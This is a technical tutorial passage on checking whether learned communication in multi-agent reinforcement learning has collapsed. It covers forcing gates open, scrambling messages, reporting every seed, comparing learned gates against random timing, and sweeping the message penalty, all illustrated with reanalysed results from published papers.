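Even with the right baselines, an average can hide a closed channel. In Secret Pairs, a task from Vijay and colleagues, six agents form three pairs and act for 20 steps. One agent in each pair knows a secret, which is which of five actions earns a point, and the secret changes every five steps. Each agent has a separate gate for each teammate, so an informed agent can message only its partner, and ideally it does so four times, once for each secret. The table shows the results with Gumbel-Softmax gates and λ = 0.01. The informed agents scored 20 with all three networks.

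| Network | "Receiver" reward | Messages per "sender" | Messages per "receiver" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 15.96 ± 5.67 | 10.73 | 6.19 |
| TarMAC | 11.97 ± 8.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TarMAC-Sigmoid | 13.28 ± 7.84 | 3.80 | 1.95 |

TarMAC's agents sent nothing, yet the receivers apparently scored 12 out of 20. Blind guessing among five actions would score only 4. Vijay and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a silent team could show a score of 12 in two ways.

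The scores in the "receiver" column may be averages over both informed agents and guessers. If half the agents score 20 and half score 4, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 8, close to the published figures. Receivers may instead find each secret by trial and error. An agent that tries the five actions in turn is equally likely to score 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1 before the secret changes, so it averages 3 points per secret and 12 per episode. But the standard deviation of its score between episodes would be only about 2.8, well below the published figure.

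The message counts also favor the first explanation. Vijay and colleagues write that only informed agents sent messages in their best team, which used CommNet, but the table lists 6.19 messages for each of its receivers. This makes sense if the "receivers" include informed agents. However, the trainer forced the gates open in free episodes, so an average over free and charged episodes could also come to about 12. Under either explanation, TarMAC's agents sent nothing when they could choose.

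The ambiguity also affects how good the best result looks. A message takes one step to arrive, so a perfect receiver that guesses while it waits scores 4.2 points per secret, or 16.8 in total. If CommNet's 15.96 is an average over uninformed agents only, they are close to perfect. If half of the agents in that average already know the secret, the uninformed ones score only about 12. Reporting the reward separately for agents that need messages, next to the score for guessing, would have resolved the ambiguity.

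### Force the gate open

If a quiet team scores well below the always-on team, the next check is to force its gates open, without further training, and measure the task reward again. If the reward rises towards the always-on score, the protocol still works and the gates are blocking useful messages. If the reward doesn't change, the senders no longer produce useful messages or the receivers ignore them.

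A fall in reward is harder to interpret. Receivers that have learned to act on a few messages may do badly when messages arrive at every step. In CommNet, opening all the gates also mixes the one useful message with messages from agents that have no useful information. It's safer to open one agent's gate at a time, at a step when that agent has useful information to send.

In Secret, that means making the informed agent broadcast once, at the first step. Vijay and colleagues' CommNet team with Gumbel-Softmax gates scored 12.3. If its receivers interpreted the secret correctly whenever they received it, a forced broadcast should raise the score to about 19 without retraining.

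This test is less disruptive for teams trained with ECNet's flag, because setting the flag to "free" usually opens the gates, and the agents experienced that setting throughout training. The test doesn't help to assess the gate in ETCNet. The second stage of training there changes only the gate, so opening every gate restores exactly the original always-on team, and the result is known in advance.

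### Scramble the messages and watch the receivers

A team may not be communicating even if its gate is open and its messages are informative. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on games in which both act at the same time and a table gives each agent's reward. The researchers drew new tables every round and showed them to both agents, who could exchange messages without penalty before acting.

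The messages looked meaningful because they carried information about what the sender would do next. Lowe and colleagues measured this as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action. They then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the receiver. The next table shows the mutual information for games with two, four and eight actions per agent.

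| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive normally | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages arrive instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Messages were about as informative when no agent could receive them as when they were received, and the agents earned about the same reward. The messages stayed informative because they came from the same internal layers as the agent's actions. Those layers had learned to sort situations by the action to take, so even an untrained message output reflected some of that sorting. The same is likely in CommNet and IC3Net, whose messages are the agents' hidden states.

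The receivers had little to gain from the messages, because both agents could see the reward tables and a separate network predicted an agent's action about as well without that agent's message as with it. A message can therefore be informative but redundant. These agents also had partly conflicting interests, so the result shows what can go wrong but not how often it happens in cooperative teams.

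To detect listening, Lowe and colleagues keep the receiver's observation $o$ fixed, try each possible message $m$, and measure how much the receiver's action probabilities π change:

$$\text{influence} = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a \pi(a \mid o, m)\, \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid o, m)}{\sum_{m'} p(m')\,\pi(a \mid o, m')}$$

Here $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender chooses $m$. The result is zero if the receiver acts the same way whichever message it receives. In the three games, influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89%, 98% and almost 100% of rounds. The published minimums are not zero but 1.39, 1.79 and 2.30, the natural logarithms of the numbers of available messages (4, 6 and 10). Comparing results requires subtracting these minimums first.

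Checking logged data for correlations between messages and actions can miss communication that affects the receiver's decisions. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and the best reply depends on the current reward table. Because the tables vary at random, a receiver that uses every message will still choose each action about equally often after any given announcement, so the correlation over many rounds will be close to zero.

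A receiver can react even to noise, so influence alone doesn't show that messages help. It's important to also measure the task reward with altered messages. The simplest method is to replace them with zeros, but Lowe and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar input can make a network fail even if the messages carried nothing useful. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested both zeros and random values. Performance fell significantly with each, which is stronger evidence that the messages helped than a fall with zeros alone.

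*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a paper on route planning for many agents, shuffled messages between agents. The receivers got real messages from the wrong senders, and success dropped. In Secret, though, a shuffled message from the informed agent would still contain the secret. A better choice there is a message that the same agent sent at the same step of another episode. This keeps the gate's timing and the usual range of messages but makes the content wrong.

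*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) replaced all messages in a trained team with the constant 0, and success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%. When agents could see only part of the grid, it fell from 31.9% to 30.3%. Drops this small show at most a minor benefit from communication, although the paper presents them as confirmation that agents actively use their messages.

A large drop in reward when trained agents lose their messages doesn't prove that the task requires communication. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), the reward on one simulated robot task fell from 2,527 to 982 when agents learned with messages but acted without them. According to the paper, only a model trained without messages would show whether the task needs them. Agents that never had a channel may find another way to coordinate, so the silent baseline has to be trained from scratch.

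Another measure, used in *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023), is how often messages correct a wrong decision. An agent first decides from its own observation, then decides again after reading its messages. Training includes the decision without messages, so the absence of messages is not unfamiliar to the network.

A team shouldn't be judged only by a measure it was trained to improve. The listening bias from Eccles and colleagues rewards receivers for reacting to messages, so a team trained with it should show high influence. The gain in task reward is a better test for such a team.

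### Report every seed

Collapse often affects only some of the runs. In Chauhan and Bera's task with two robot arms, the runs with a learned channel and the silent runs each split into one cluster that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded, so the average success rate describes a typical run poorly. The channel moved only a few more runs into the successful cluster.

Average communication rates can mislead in the same way. For Kaman's erratic gate with 16 belief categories, the average is moderate, but few of the teams may have communicated at a moderate rate.

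Shaded bands on a plot don't solve this problem. In Karten and colleagues' comparison of IMGS-MAC with IC3Net, the band for IC3Net sometimes reached higher, although IC3Net never performed that well. A few very poor runs had widened the band in both directions. Plotting one point or line per seed would show this.

A small number of seeds can easily miss a collapse. If a share $f$ of runs collapses, the chance of seeing at least one collapse in $n$ runs is

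$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If the failure rate $f$ is 20%, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 49% with three seeds, 67% with five and 89% with ten. If all five seeds succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 45%. If all 25 of 25 seeds succeed, it is 11%.

Estimates of an effect also change as more runs are added. When Chauhan and Bera started training with a receiver that could already interpret a code, the estimated gain in success was 37 percentage points after 12 seeds, 27 after 16 and 30 after 25. Using the same seeds for both conditions also shows how many runs improved, which here was 16, while 2 got worse and 7 stayed the same.

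### Compare the gate with random timing

A team may benefit from its messages even if its gates have learned nothing about when to send them. To test the gates, the designer can train another team whose gates open at random at the same average rate.

Vijay and colleagues did this in Dynamic Cooperative Navigation, a task that Hu and colleagues had used for ETCNet. Two agents each have to reach a destination that only the other can see. The destinations occasionally move, and shorter episodes are better.

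| Gate | Communication rate | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Always open (CommNet) | 100% | 14.80 |
| Random | 50% | 18.65 |
| ETCNet | 46% | 16.50 |
| Random | 30% | 22.17 |
| ECNet, Gumbel-Softmax, λ = 0.1 | 30% | 18.72 |
| ECNet, REINFORCE, λ = 0.2 | 29% | 16.35 |
| ECNet, REINFORCE, λ = 0.4 | 16% | 17.85 |
| Random | 15% | 29.40 |

At a message rate of about 50%, ETCNet's learned gate saved only 2.2 steps over random timing. Vijay and colleagues conclude that a team doesn't need a learned gate to cut its messages that far. ECNet's REINFORCE gate saved 5.8 steps at about 30% and 11.6 at about 15%, so good timing matters more when messages are scarce.

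The delay explains much of this. A gate that opens with probability $p$ delays news by $(1-p)/p$ steps on average, which is 1 step at 50%, 2.3 steps at 30% and 5.7 steps at 15%. A one-step delay does little harm to an agent that doesn't know where to go, but a delay of nearly six steps takes up a large part of a 15-step episode.

The comparison is less fair to ETCNet than it looks. ETCNet's result matches the one in Hu and colleagues' paper, where the always-on team took 16.20 steps. ETCNet took only 0.3 more steps than this baseline, while the random gate at 50% took 3.85 more than CommNet. Hu and colleagues also reported near-optimal performance at rates of 24% and 14%, but Vijay and colleagues left those results out of their comparison.

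Random controls can also be unfair in the other direction. Hu and colleagues' random team took 35.09 steps at a target rate of 50%, almost twice as many as Vijay and colleagues' random team. Memory is one likely reason. When Hu and colleagues removed ETCNet's store of latest messages in a separate test, the agents cooperated so much worse that they drifted back towards constant communication. If the random team's receivers had no such memory, a benefit that seems to come from the gate actually came from storing messages. A random control should have the same memory, network and training time as the team it is testing.

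If random timing does as well as the learned gate, the designer can use the random gate instead. It needs no message penalty, so training can't make it block all messages.

### Sweep the penalty and draw the trade-off curve

The last check is to train teams at several values of λ, including zero, and plot task reward against communication rate, with a separate point for each seed. The silent baseline is at the left end and the always-on team at the right. The random gates form a second curve for comparison.

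An efficient method's curve stays flat as the rate falls to the lossless budget, then slopes down towards the silent baseline. Karten and colleagues found roughly this shape when they tightened IMGS-MAC's budget. A sudden drop to the silent score between two neighboring penalties may be a collapse, but it can also be the right response to the higher penalty. In Secret, for example, an ideal team goes from four messages to none once λ exceeds 3.6.

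A simple calculation distinguishes the two cases. Suppose one trained team earns task reward $R_1$ with $n_1$ messages and a quieter one earns $R_2$ with $n_2$. They are equally good at a price per message of

$$\frac{R_1 - R_2}{n_1 - n_2}$$

In Predator-Prey, Vijay and colleagues' TarMAC team with Gumbel-Softmax gates earned 46.8 points with 182 messages per agent at a message penalty of λ = 0.001, and 22.4 points with 7 messages at λ = 0.01. The team that sent more earned 24.4 more points with about 175 more messages per agent, or about 0.14 points per extra message. If the resources a message actually uses are worth less than that, the designer should deploy the team that sends more, regardless of the penalties used in training.

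With a REINFORCE gate, the designer can compare λ directly with its break-even value. If λ is lower, the quieter team would have scored higher by sending more messages, but training failed to find that policy.

The curve can also reveal poor training at the lower penalty. If training found the best policy at every penalty, raising λ would never increase the task reward. But when Vijay and colleagues raised λ from 0.001 to 0.01 for CommNet with Gumbel-Softmax gates, the reward rose from 37.5 to 44.0 while messages fell from 89 to 25 per agent. Training at the lower penalty had evidently missed a policy that earned more reward with fewer messages, so its result shouldn't count as the best the method can do at that penalty.

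### From symptoms to remedies

The table lists the most likely cause of each pattern and what to try first. Changing one thing at a time, with the same seeds, makes it easier to see which change helped.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that supports it | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate falls to almost zero before the reward rises | The penalty closed the gate before the agents had a protocol | The same team learns to communicate at λ = 0 | Start with free messages, or alternate free and charged episodes |
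| The rate and the reward fall together late in training | The penalty is too high or the budget too tight for the current protocol | Forcing the gate open restores the reward | Return to a saved team and lower λ or raise the budget |
| The gate stays open, but the reward matches the silent baseline | Receivers ignore the messages, or the messages are redundant | Scrambling changes neither actions nor reward, and a hand-written code shows whether messages could help | If they could, add a listening bias or an autoencoder; if not, remove the channel |
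| Most seeds succeed, but a few end up silent | Chance decides whether the protocol forms before the gate closes | Runs form two clusters, and the failed ones went quiet early | Delay the penalty until each run beats the silent baseline, and report the failure rate |
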